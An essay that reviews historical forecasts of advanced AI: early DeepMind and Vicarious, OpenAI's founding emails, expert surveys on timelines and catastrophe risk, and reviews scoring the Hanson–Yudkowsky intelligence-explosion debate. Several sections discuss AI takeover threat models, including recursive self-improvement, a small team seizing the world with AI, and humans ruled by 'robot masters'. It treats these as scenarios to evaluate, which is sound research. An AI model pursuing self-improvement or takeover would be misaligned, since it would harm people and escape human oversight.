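Musk's other AI investment was Vicarious, a California company founded in 2010, the same year as DeepMind. He said he had invested in both to keep an eye on AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Jeff Bezos of Amazon also backed Vicarious. BGR quoted the company's plan for a "unified algorithmic architecture" with human-level vision, language and motor control. In 2014 an outsider could easily have thought the two companies equally likely to succeed.

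| | DeepMind | Vicarious |
|---|---|---|
| Design | General-purpose neural networks that learn mainly by trial and error | A model of vision inspired by the brain, with built-in assumptions about outlines and surfaces |
| Early success | Atari games | Solving captchas |
| Main advantage | The same method works for many tasks | Needs very few examples |
| Sale | To Google in 2014, reportedly for about £400 million | To a sister company of Google in 2022, reportedly for about $100 million |
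| Later role | Became the center of Google's AI research | Its engineers moved to a robotics company, and some researchers joined DeepMind |

Vicarious's program was impressive because it could recognize a distorted letter after seeing only a few examples, as people can, while ordinary neural networks needed vastly more. The company achieved this by building in knowledge about how objects look. But that knowledge didn't help with language, and more data or compute would not have supplied what the designers had left out. DeepMind's programs used data much less efficiently than Vicarious's, but they could use nearly any data and any amount of compute.

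The difference between Vicarious and DeepMind resembles the one between Watson and AlexNet. It was visible in principle by 2014, although Vicarious published so little that outsiders would have struggled to see it. Musk's investments don't show that he saw it, because he gave the same reason for both and apparently didn't prefer one design to the other. Buying shares in several companies is a sensible way to watch a field. His investments are therefore good evidence that he took the danger seriously, but very weak evidence that he could tell which company would matter.

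### What the founders did about it

In a 2009 blog post, written before he started DeepMind, Legg criticized the Singularity Institute for relying entirely on one carefully controlled project that would produce a provably correct design. He preferred an organization that worked like a venture capital firm. It would fund several promising teams, drop those that made no progress, and develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team started to make serious progress, the organization would focus on making that team's design as safe as possible.

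The plan was a better account of how AI would advance than the Institute's, because it relied on trying things and keeping what worked. Its weakness was the shift to safety. Someone has to notice that serious progress has begun, and Anthropic, which had strong reasons to watch for it, admitted in 2026 that it had noticed a significant acceleration only afterward. The team must also be willing to slow down while its competitors continue.

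When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the founders reportedly made it a condition that Google set up an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. This is stronger evidence of concern than statements in an interview, because insisting on such an unusual condition risked losing the deal. It suggests they believed they might build something dangerous, when their best public result was a program that played seven Atari games. The board seems to have achieved little as a safeguard. Google never published its members' names, and later accounts describe only one meeting, which Musk hosted at SpaceX in 2015.

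By then Musk was discussing a rival laboratory with Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator. In an email of May 25, 2015, made public through Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", run as a nonprofit so that the technology would belong to the world, with startup-like pay for the staff. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. In June, Altman proposed that the laboratory aim to create the first general AI and treat safety as "a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed.

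They announced OpenAI that December. In another released email, from 2017, OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever reminded Musk that he feared Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and said they shared the concern.

These emails matter because their writers had only each other to impress. They show that people with money and inside knowledge thought general AI might be near enough to compete over, in the same year that Ng compared the danger to crowding on Mars. They also show that the founders were worried largely about who would control the technology. This is different from worrying that a program would improve itself beyond anyone's control, so evidence for one worry shouldn't be counted as evidence for the other. The founders' motives weren't purely protective either, since they wanted to get there first themselves, as well as to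 stop Google from doing so.

OpenAI's founders and their backers pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI later said that it had received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. This was still far more than the $25 million that Goertzel had wanted for OpenCog, and OpenAI spent it on the right approach, deep learning. The laboratory worked on deep learning from the beginning, and Sutskever had already helped to build AlexNet.

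The forecast "Google will do it first" is impossible to score cleanly because the people who believed it changed the outcome. Google's researchers invented the transformer in 2017, as one might have expected of the company with the most talent and compute. OpenAI then used it to build the GPT models and released ChatGPT in 2022, which pushed Google to merge its own AI team with DeepMind the following year. Altman's plan stopped Google from developing the technology alone, but it also gave Google a competitor to race against.

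## What expert surveys of 2009 to 2013 predicted

Four surveys from 2009 to 2013 recorded what groups of AI researchers, philosophers and other academics expected from AI. People usually quote these surveys for their predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, but the organizers also asked which designs would lead to it, who would build it, how fast it would surpass humans and how bad the outcome might be.

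### Who answered

The four groups of respondents were small, and three of the surveys drew heavily on people who already took the subject seriously.

- In March 2009 Ben Goertzel and two colleagues questioned 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington, DC, on building general intelligence. According to *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), all but four were doing AI research, and six were PhD students.
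- Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, reported on a paper poll at a conference that their Oxford institute held in January 2011. They got 35 replies, a response rate of about 41%. Eight of the respondents worked in AI or robotics and six in philosophy.
- From 2011 Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong user, emailed questions to well-known researchers and to people his readers suggested, and published the answers under their names. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) counts 37 experts, of whom 20 gave a full set of dates.
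- Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, invited 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. They approached people from a conference on the philosophy of AI, two conferences on general AI and a Greek professional association, as well as the 100 most-cited living AI researchers.

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents came from the conferences on general AI, and only 29 from the list of most-cited researchers. Most people who attend such conferences think general AI is possible. The conference group was also the most likely to reply, and typically gave earlier dates.

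Attendees at a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research were more skeptical. The organizers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and 41% of 123 voters said it would take more than 50 years, while another 41% said never. The question set a higher bar than the later surveys did, so the answers aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that forecasts depended heavily on who was asked.

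Skeptics could also refuse to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, told Müller and Bostrom that their questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who hadn't replied, and got three answers. The two from the most-cited list gave earlier dates than their group's median. This slightly eases the worry that skeptics were underrepresented, but two people can't tell us much about the other 69 on that list who didn't reply.

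Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, thought only the most-cited group avoided the usual problems. In most other surveys, the respondents were mostly not AI scientists, were enthusiasts for human-level AI, or were not chosen by any objective standard.

### The designs they favored

Goertzel and his colleagues offered respondents eight options for the software behind the first human-level AI, including neural networks, probability theory, evolutionary learning and a large hand-coded knowledge base like Cyc's. A strong majority preferred an "integrative design" that combined several methods, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. Probability theory had the most support of the specific techniques, but none had strong support from more than a few people.

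Goertzel's own project, OpenCog, was an integrative design, so the answers probably reflected what people at this conference were already building. Coding agents in 2026 arguably fit those answers because they combine a language model with tools for searching files and running programs, but nearly all of their abilities come from one trained network, not from separate programs like OpenCog's.

The same participants doubted that money would help. Asked to imagine $100 billion a year for research on general AI, they moved their dates by only a few years. (A typo reduced the sum to $1 billion on some forms.) Many thought progress needed theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people, and some thought so much money would slow the field down by attracting people who cared more about grants than research. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (*How long until human-level AI?*, 2011) found the participants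 especially skeptical of concentrating the money on a few approaches.

They had a good reason for this. Japan's expensive Fifth Generation project of the 1980s had backed a single approach and failed, and in 2009 a government might well have spent the $100 billion on another wrong design. Several participants recommended modest grants to many different groups, which would have left some money for neural networks. But the participants did not foresee how much money would matter once researchers had a method that kept improving with more compute and data.

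Müller and Bostrom asked a broader question, namely which research approaches "might contribute the most" to machines that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could tick as many of 17 boxes as they liked. These were the most popular choices, with a few others for comparison:

| Approach | Share choosing it | Role in the systems speeding up AI research by 2026 |
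|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% | Small |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% | Small |
| Algorithms from computational neuroscience | 42.0% | Small |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% | Central |
| Faster computing hardware | 37.3% | Central |
| Large-scale datasets | 35.5% | Central |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% | Small |
| A method nobody yet knew | 32.5% | Arguable, since the transformer dates from 2017 |
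| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% | None |
| Evolutionary algorithms | 29.0% | Small, as in AlphaEvolve |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% | Small |

The three central ingredients came fourth, fifth and sixth, which is better than it might look because the order near the top means little. Only about 14 more people chose cognitive science than neural networks, and with 170 replies, chance alone could move each percentage by about seven points even in a random sample. Respondents were right to put neural networks well ahead of logic-based systems such as Cyc.

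However, ticking a box committed a respondent to very little. The percentages add up to about 470, so the average respondent chose nearly five approaches. Someone who ticked neural networks along with cognitive science, robots, brain emulation and swarm intelligence had not indicated which of them most deserved attention.

A more useful forecast would have combined neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets. If respondents had chosen each answer independently, about 5% would have chosen all three, or nine of the 170. The real number may have been higher, since a person who believes in learning from data has reason to choose all three, but the published percentages only give a separate total for each answer, all three in the middle of the list.

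Averaging also hid a disagreement about whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in detail and running the copy on a computer. At the general-AI conferences, 46% of respondents chose it, but none of the most-cited researchers did, and so far those researchers have been right. The overall figure of 29% makes emulation look like a respectable minority view throughout the field, including among its leading researchers.

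Müller and Bostrom's survey began in November 2012, shortly after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. The most-cited researchers answered the following May, so they had more time to hear about the win, but they were not significantly more likely than the other groups to choose neural networks. Either the win hadn't yet impressed them or the sample was too small to show that it had.

The Oxford poll also included a question about how closely the first human-level AI would resemble a brain. Of the 32 people who answered, 8 expected a brain emulation, 12 expected something substantially inspired by biology, and 12 expected a machine as different from a brain as a plane is from a bird. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that this could easily be an even split. It is hard to say which of the two groups of 12 came closer, because neural networks began as a simplified model of brain cells, but language models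 owe most of their design to engineers' experiments on computers.

One of Kruel's readers suggested asking each expert about theoretical systems such as AIXI and the Gödel machine, and Kruel added the question. The reader worried that many researchers thought of AI as machine learning, and that it was "clearly silly" to imagine such limited designs improving themselves. Like others at the time, the reader treated self-rewriting as the sign to look for, so the question tested whether experts knew the designs that turned out to matter less.

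### Builders and warning signs

Sandberg and Bostrom asked respondents to divide 100% among the kinds of organization that might build human-level AI first. Industry, academia and the military received the most, with no statistically significant difference among the three. Small independent groups and open-source projects generally received less.

This was a good judgment about small groups. Goertzel and the young Yudkowsky had been confident in small teams, but large organizations built the systems that were speeding up AI research by 2026. Those organizations were all companies, so someone who watched universities and the military just as closely would have directed two-thirds of their effort to the wrong places. One respondent suggested that human-level AI might emerge accidentally from a narrow AI project. That partly anticipated language models, which learned a wide range of skills from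 the narrow task of predicting text, although the laboratories that built the leading models were aiming for general AI.

At AGI-09, Goertzel and his colleagues asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity was if the first AI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Opinions "diverged wildly". Four of the 21 respondents put the chance above 60% whoever built it. Most of the others thought the builder mattered but disagreed about which was most dangerous, partly because some feared the AI itself and others feared the people controlling it.

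The most practical question in the Oxford poll was whether any milestone would make people expect human-level AI within five years. A good answer would have told readers what to watch for. Ten of the 24 published answers involved emulating a brain or matching an animal, such as a mouse, a dog or a monkey. The others included:

- winning a debate in the style of the Oxford Union
- an AI that writes the world's best chess program
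- a "toddler AGI", or the intelligence of a seven- or eight-year-old child
- AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones
- "artificial computer scientists" that invent very useful new algorithms
- an AI that is a human-level AI researcher

The animal milestones were based on the assumption that AI would develop in roughly the order of evolution. Language models instead learned to write essays and programs without first being able to find food or build a nest, so a person waiting for a convincing artificial mouse would have had no warning.

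The answers about research were much better because they named the ability on which Good's argument depends. AlphaEvolve's discoveries in 2025 arguably met the milestone about new algorithms. If so, the person who proposed it should have expected human-level AI by 2030, which is still possible. The human-level AI researcher is a more direct sign, and nobody seems to have built one by November 2026, when METR found that AI couldn't yet independently make major contributions to training. But this milestone comes very late, and the self-improvement that people wanted warning about may be well under way by the time an AI can do everything an AI researcher does.

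None of these answers would have helped anyone choose a design to watch in 2011.

### How fast and how dangerous

Kruel asked directly about an intelligence explosion. His question was how likely a human-level AI was to modify itself until it was vastly more capable than people, within hours, within days or within five years. Three of his experts show how far apart the answers were:

| Expert | Within hours | Within days | Within five years |
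|---|---|---|---|
| Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research | 5% | 50% | 90% |
| Michael Littman, who worked on reinforcement learning | About 0 | About 0 | 1% |
| Abram Demski, a PhD student, if the AI gets no more computing power | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Demski, if it does get more | 1% | 5% | 90% |

Littman argued that intelligence involves trying things in the world and seeing what works, so a machine couldn't make itself much smarter just by examining itself. Demski thought intelligence came from knowledge and processing power, so an AI on a fixed computer could keep learning but couldn't gain processing power by rewriting its code.

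Demski gave the most informative of the three answers by saying what the result would depend on. Compute has been very important to AI progress since then, but Demski's argument largely left out better algorithms, which have let developers do much more with the same hardware. Nilsson gave no reasons for his numbers, so we can learn little from them yet. We can't yet tell whether any of the three answers is right, because the question is about what happens after AI reaches human level.

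The experts also disagreed about whether the question made sense. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist in London, called it "rather silly" and said the scenario wouldn't happen. Richard Loosemore, who was designing an AI modeled on human psychology, thought a rapid rise was nearly certain if the builders used good techniques.

Müller and Bostrom asked a milder version, about how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions once they could do most jobs as well as a typical person. They didn't say that the machine had to improve itself, so human researchers could do the work. Their four groups differed considerably:

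| Group | Replies | Superintelligence within 2 years (median) | Within 30 years (median) | Existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 43 | 10% | 60% | 18% |
| General-AI conferences | 72 | 15% | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 5% | 55% | 6% |
| Most-cited researchers | 29 | 5% | 50% | 8% |

The leading researchers thought a sudden takeoff was unlikely but gave a 50% chance of superintelligence within a generation of human-level AI. On average, they put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8%, a substantial risk. A few very worried people could have raised that average a lot, so the typical researcher may have given a smaller number.

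Kruel's experts were less worried. He asked how likely "badly done" AI was to cause human extinction. The AI researcher Pat Hayes answered, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Others put the probability below or near 1%. AI Impacts concluded that most of the experts found extinction implausible. Michael Dyer, a computer scientist who worked on language, was an exception. He thought humans were certain to lose their dominance, and that their survival would depend on whether their "robot masters" kept some of them around.

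The wording may explain part of this difference. Kruel used "badly done" to mean any self-modifying general AI that nobody had proved harmless. Few experts thought such a proof was possible, so the phrase covered almost any self-modifying general AI. But a reader could easily take it to mean an AI with obvious faults.

Nilsson gave a 90% chance that AI would rise to superhuman ability within five years, but only a 0.01% chance that AI would cause human extinction this century. Some LessWrong users found this inconsistent. It could be consistent if he expected people to keep control of the machines' purposes. He had defined human-level AI as machines that could do about 80% of human jobs, and one user pointed out that a machine built to fill orders has no reason to take over the world. Either way, his answers show that a person could expect an intelligence explosion without expecting a disaster,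 so we can't use a forecast of one to score a forecast of the other.

A few of the dismissals included claims about AI's abilities that people can already check. John Tromp, who studied algorithms and board games, expected computers to master only "well-defined and specialized tasks" in his lifetime (about 40 years). A little over ten years later, chatbots could discuss almost any subject and write programs from vague instructions. Tromp judged a narrower question well, winning a $1,000 bet that no program would beat him at Go by the end of 2010, but knowing the limits of Go programs was a poor guide to what language models would do.

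### The question about Watson

Only one forecast in the Oxford poll could be checked quickly. Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants how likely IBM's Watson was to win its *Jeopardy!* match a month later. The answers ranged from 30% to 90%, with a median of 64.5%, and Watson won.

Forecasters often grade such answers with a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 1:

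median forecast: (1 − 0.645)² ≈ 0.13

coin toss: (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25

The median answer scored better than a coin toss, but one result is very little evidence of whether the participants were good forecasters. If Watson had lost, the same answer would have scored 0.42. Even if 64.5% had been exactly the right probability, a person giving it would have scored worse than the coin toss more than a third of the time. Their average advantage would have been only about 0.02 per question, so it would take roughly 170 separate questions of this kind to distinguish it clearly from luck.

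The score also rewards confident guesses that happen to be right. The most confident answer, 90%, scored 0.01, but someone who gave 90% to every machine in every contest would have scored the same on this one. One participant wrote that Watson had already won, confusing a practice match with the real one.

More questions about quiz matches would not have solved the main problem, because predicting which line of design would eventually speed up AI research required different knowledge from predicting the result of a match. In January 2011, Watson was a finished system that had already played many practice games, and its match was only weeks away.

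### The dates

Each survey also asked for the years by which human-level AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The medians were:

| Survey | What had to arrive | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 | AI that passes a Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Oxford poll | AI that can replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel | AI about as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
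| Müller and Bostrom | AI that does most jobs as well as a typical person | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The three later surveys each used a different definition of human-level AI, and no AI clearly met any of them by late 2026. That is consistent with the 10% dates that have passed, since the forecasters gave a 90% chance that human-level AI would arrive later. All the 50% and 90% dates are still in the future. Kruel's definition is the most relevant to self-improvement because it covers the skills needed to build AI. His experts' date of 2035 looks reasonable now that AI writes most of Anthropic's code.

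The Turing test is harder to score. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025, but the AGI-09 organizers had told any participants who asked that they should think of an hour-long conversation, because a chatbot might get through a short one with tricks. One participant saw a similar problem with another milestone in the survey, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, and warned that progress in language processing might let a program pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a third-grader.

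The respondents disagreed more than the medians suggest. In the Oxford poll, the dates by which they gave human-level AI an even chance ranged from 2030 to 3050, and two people thought it was impossible, so some of them must be very wrong. Loosemore, one of Kruel's experts, gave a 90% chance that AI would match people in all four technical fields by 2025, but that year it was still well short of them in scientific research.

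Muehlhauser, who had followed these forecasts for years, concluded that they showed "very little" about when human-level AI would arrive. He found that almost nobody explained their reasoning well enough for others to see where they disagreed. Kruel's interviews were a partial exception because he published the experts' reasons alongside their names. Readers could compare Shane Legg's arguments with everyone else's, whereas the median date only combined his forecast with those of nineteen other experts.

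### More recent surveys

Later organizers surveyed far more people and chose them by their publications. In AI Impacts' list of surveys, the median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, in which 1,714 researchers gave dates. The 2023 survey's date is only three years earlier than the Oxford poll's, but the expected wait had shrunk from 39 years to 24. Most of that change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT became popular.

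Wording still mattered in the 2023 survey, where asking about the full automation of labor instead of human-level AI moved the median by more than 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. A machine that could do every task better than people should be able to do every job, so the two dates should be fairly close. Many researchers apparently had no settled view of when either would happen.

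In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about AI's future. The median expert thought AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. Gizmodo contrasted the panel's caution with the predictions of company leaders such as Sam Altman, who expected general AI before the end of Donald Trump's presidential term.

The panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. One quarter of the experts gave 81%, and another quarter gave 30%. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved using AI in November 2026. That favors the more confident quarter, but their estimate was for 2040 and doesn't show whether they expected a proof so soon.

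## Later reviews that scored the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on a blog in 2008 and in person in 2011, and both wrote more for the debate up to 2013. It runs to about 700 pages of reasons with almost no probabilities, whereas the expert surveys recorded many probabilities but few reasons. Yudkowsky and several reviewers have since gone back to the debate to work out who was right.

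### Two rules for deciding what to watch

Yudkowsky tended to imagine what he called "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small programming team combines some deep new insights of its own with published ones and writes an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares Hanson's view to the way gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railroads, with many people contributing over decades.

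The page numbers below refer to the debate as Hanson and Yudkowsky published it in 2013.

| Issue | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI still lacked | About ten insights, perhaps only one or two important ones | Thousands of small insights, since powerful ones are rare | 445, 450; 10, 496 |
| Compute | A 2008 desktop could probably run a mind as smart as a human's | Future machines will owe their abilities mainly to content and compute | 257; 497 |
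| Human knowledge | The right architecture matters far more, as with humans and chimpanzees | Accumulated culture would beat a better brain that lacked it | 448; 449 |
| Sharing between projects | Designs are incompatible, so gains stay where someone made them | Designs converge on a standard, so gains spread | 278; 339–340 |

Yudkowsky's position was a reason to watch small teams with clever theories, and Hanson's to watch whoever had the most data and hardware. Hanson's position also implied that no single project would get far ahead of the others.

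### Scoring by surprise

In 2023, a LessWrong user called 1a3orn made the most careful attempt to score the debate. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* covers only the published debate, so 1a3orn could not pick the best or worst remarks from either man's whole career. 1a3orn left out claims on which little evidence had arrived, and mostly chose claims that the speaker had made more than once. For each claim, 1a3orn asked whether the following fifteen years would have surprised Hanson's followers or Yudkowsky's followers more.

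This is a sensible test, but it requires guessing at probabilities that neither man gave. If Hanson's view implied a 60% chance that AI designs would become standardized and Yudkowsky's implied 20%, standardization would favor Hanson by three to one. If Yudkowsky's view implied 50% instead, standardization would favor Hanson by only 1.2 to one.

1a3orn sided with Yudkowsky on two questions. The first was Cyc, which Yudkowsky had dismissed and Hanson had praised. The second was whole brain emulation, which Hanson thought slightly more likely than human-programmed AI to arrive first. 1a3orn counted the emulation verdict as only a small point for Yudkowsky, because both men had been very uncertain about dates. It deserves more weight now that AI does much of the work of building AI, while emulating a human brain still looks distant.

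### Whether improvements spread

Yudkowsky thought AI systems would find it hard to exchange what they had learned. If two systems each saw an apple and formed their own concepts, their thoughts would be "written in a different language", even if the same programmers had built both. He expected the same difficulty to stop improvements in one project from helping another. Hanson answered that new technologies usually start out in many forms, as cars did when some ran on steam, before settling on one that later seems obvious.

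1a3orn gave both points to Hanson. Most AI developers had settled on neural networks, and largely on the transformer, so a better transformer helped with speech and images as well as text. Developers could also adapt a language model to handle images, or average the weights of two models that shared the same initial training to combine features of both.

Several commenters on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* disputed its verdict on learned content. One would have scored it for Yudkowsky, because developers mostly train each new system from scratch and reuse very little. Another noted that averaging models works only if they share their early training, which rules out most pairs of large models. Someone replied that hobbyists were already improving small models by training them on text from GPT-4. Hanson still seems closer to the truth, but his lead on learned content is smaller than 1a3orn thought.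 His lead on shared methods was much larger in 2023, because researchers had published AlexNet and the transformer, so everyone could copy them.

By late 2026 this second verdict looked less certain. Anthropic had unreleased models ahead of its public ones and was withholding details that could help competitors, so some gains stayed inside one company, as Yudkowsky had predicted.

But Yudkowsky's reason was different: he thought an improvement to one AI would be useless to an AI with different source code, whereas Anthropic kept its methods secret because competitors *could* use them. Secrecy is also a weaker barrier than incompatibility, since employees change jobs and competitors can rediscover an idea. Hanson was right that improvements to one AI could work in others, but he was too confident that they would spread.

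### Compute and algorithms

1a3orn considered compute perhaps the most important trend of the period and gave Hanson a clear win on it. The amount of compute in AI training runs doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, a roughly 65,000-fold increase. Yudkowsky had repeatedly argued against the idea that AI would need as much computing power as a brain. He allowed that a large organization might develop AI on huge amounts of hardware, but he found that scenario hard to analyze because he expected AI "to be mostly about algorithms".

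One commenter replied with a thought experiment that compared sending modern AI chips back to 2008 without any research papers to sending the papers without the chips. The commenter expected the papers to help more, because people in 2008 had no use for so much compute until they had algorithms that could exploit it. This may be right, but it differs from Yudkowsky's claim. Researchers with the papers would soon have bought far more hardware, so anyone expecting the advance to come from a few desktops in a basement would still have been wrong.

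Another commenter pointed out that a laptop can run an already trained language model. 1a3orn replied that such models were much less capable than the large ones and couldn't keep learning, while Yudkowsky had been talking about a human-level mind.

Yudkowsky later said that AI progress relied on huge compute because of researchers' "cognitive limitations", not because of a basic fact about computer science. A far more efficient algorithm may well exist, and nobody can currently rule out that it would run on a 2008 desktop. His mistake was in predicting how people would actually get to powerful AI.

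The speed-up at Anthropic supports Yudkowsky's view a little here, since it probably came from better methods rather than faster growth in compute. He had written that he expected "returns on algorithms to dominate" during an intelligence explosion, so he could turn out to be right about a later stage. But the agents that look for better methods run on the same enormous amounts of hardware, and need more of it for their experiments.

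### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying any human games. A neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning. The program used these suggestions to look several moves ahead and find a better move than the network would have chosen alone. It then trained the network to imitate the better move, and repeated this over many games against itself. After three days it was better than any human.

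Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that this favored his side in three ways:

- Human players had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and the program got better when DeepMind left all of it out. Hanson had expected such knowledge to prevent rapid gains.
- One laboratory had pulled far ahead, apparently because of Google's special chips, its own expertise, or both. Hanson had expected progress to depend on parts from many companies.
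- In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. This happened without self-improvement, so a program that could also improve itself might advance even faster.

Yudkowsky accepted that Go is a closed game and that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI. He admitted that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did". He was therefore closer than Hanson on this question but had not predicted the result.

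Hanson replied a few days later that he had never denied that simple programs could do well at narrow tasks. Computers, for example, have long used short, general methods to sort lists better than people can. In his view, AlphaGo Zero was one more such tool, and the question was whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across tasks as varied as the whole economy's. Most useful software combines simple tools in very complicated ways, so he didn't expect one last tool to give its inventors an overwhelming lead. He thought the best evidence would be the eventual complexity of systems that were both powerful and broad. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said he could also change his mind if he saw big, "lumpy" innovations make a large difference to a system's performance.

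Hanson's reply was reasonable in 2017, because success at Go is weak evidence of ability at tasks without fixed rules or a clear winner. But he also wrote that at past rates of progress human-level AI might take centuries. That estimate, which 1a3orn did not score, looks very poor in 2026.

### What language models did to the argument

Language models are the strong, broad systems that Hanson was waiting for, and they offer support for both men's views. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented under Yudkowsky's essay that much of it applied equally to GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple, standard design with a great deal of compute beat more specialized programs. In Hanson's favor, developers trained these models on a large part of everything people have written. 1a3orn noted that the paper on Google's PaLM 2 model credits 18 people for the data, more than for the architecture.

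In a review of the debate, 1a3orn declined to name a winner on whether human content matters, but argued that later game-playing programs needed human examples to get started. This was true of DeepMind's StarCraft II program. OpenAI's Dota 2 program learned by playing against itself, although people wrote rules for some of its choices.

Developments since 2023 also support both men. Training on problems with checkable answers is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned, but developers start with a model that has already learned from human text. So far, Hanson has been right that general ability needs a great deal of human content. He was wrong about how AI would get it. Nobody had to enter the content by hand or buy it from a specialist company for each subject. One simple learning method absorbed most of it, which allowed a single laboratory to build a system that could do many kinds of work.

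In a discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky said the generality of GPT-3 supported his side of the debate. By his account, Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for many subjects, and Yudkowsky had replied that humans design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex". 1a3orn searched the published debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find this argument. Yudkowsky did say in the debate that an AI able to do human-like biology research would probably be able to learn many other jobs. He was claiming that advanced AI would have broad abilities, not that a simple design would be enough to produce them.

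GPT-3 still counts against Hanson, whose preference for many specialized parts gave little reason to expect it. But Yudkowsky has said that he was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity such systems needed. He now thinks AI could reach interesting levels, perhaps beyond human ability, without recursive self-improvement. He also thinks the outcome was even further from Hanson's position than his own arguments had been. That is fair if the disagreement was about how general AI could be and how fast it could advance, but on compute, events favored Hanson.

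The last disagreement was over whether progress takes a few big insights or many small ones, and the answer depends heavily on how people count insights. 1a3orn leaned toward Hanson, partly because Sam Altman had described GPT-4 as a hundred or so small improvements on GPT-3. A commenter thought the main difference between the two models was more compute, and expected somebody to match GPT-4 with very simple code within two or three years.

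Only a handful of big ideas separate AlexNet from the coding agents of 2026, so Yudkowsky's guess of "about ten" insights could easily be correct. But he expected those insights to let a small team build self-improving AI. Each idea instead needed years of scaling up and fixing problems, often by hundreds of people, before it produced a much more capable system.

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall. The evidence from 2026 makes the result closer, because it strengthens Yudkowsky's point on emulation and weakens Hanson's on sharing. It still doesn't support the scenario in which a small team in a basement takes over the world with AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has often debated Yudkowsky, noted that AI projects had become billion-dollar efforts, and that nine people taking over the world with AI looked "even more improbable and crazy" than it had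 in 2008.

The basement scenario still has defenders. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes expects a small team to build a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within weeks, using very little compute. He expects this from a future kind of AI that works more like a brain, not from language models. Language models have needed enormous resources, but this is only indirect evidence against his view, because a different design might not need them.

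### Garfinkel's selected examples

In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, examined how far people should trust Yudkowsky's later view that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, which interested him more than the debate itself. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* gives six examples of what he saw as overconfidence. They include the Institute's missed dates for its own AI and a 1999 prediction, made when Yudkowsky was about twenty, that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and probably lead to human extinction.

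When Hanson asked about the economy growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky said this didn't sound right except perhaps at the very end, after an AI had developed nanotechnology. He suggested that reaching a critical point would take some years, followed by a rise of two to six orders of magnitude before nanotechnology. Garfinkel thought even this milder version needed much stronger arguments than Yudkowsky had offered.

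One of those arguments was that the human genome fits in less than a gigabyte, so the design of a mind can't be very complicated. Garfinkel was willing to accept that about 10 million lines of code might be enough to produce a system with a person's abilities. But a short program can need an enormous computer. Language models are a later example, since the code that defines one is fairly short but training it can take months on many thousands of chips.

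Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. The examples establish that Yudkowsky had made confident mistakes, but not how often he made them. A critic could compile the same kind of list of six mistakes from someone who got 10 of 100 predictions wrong or from someone who got 60 of 100 wrong.

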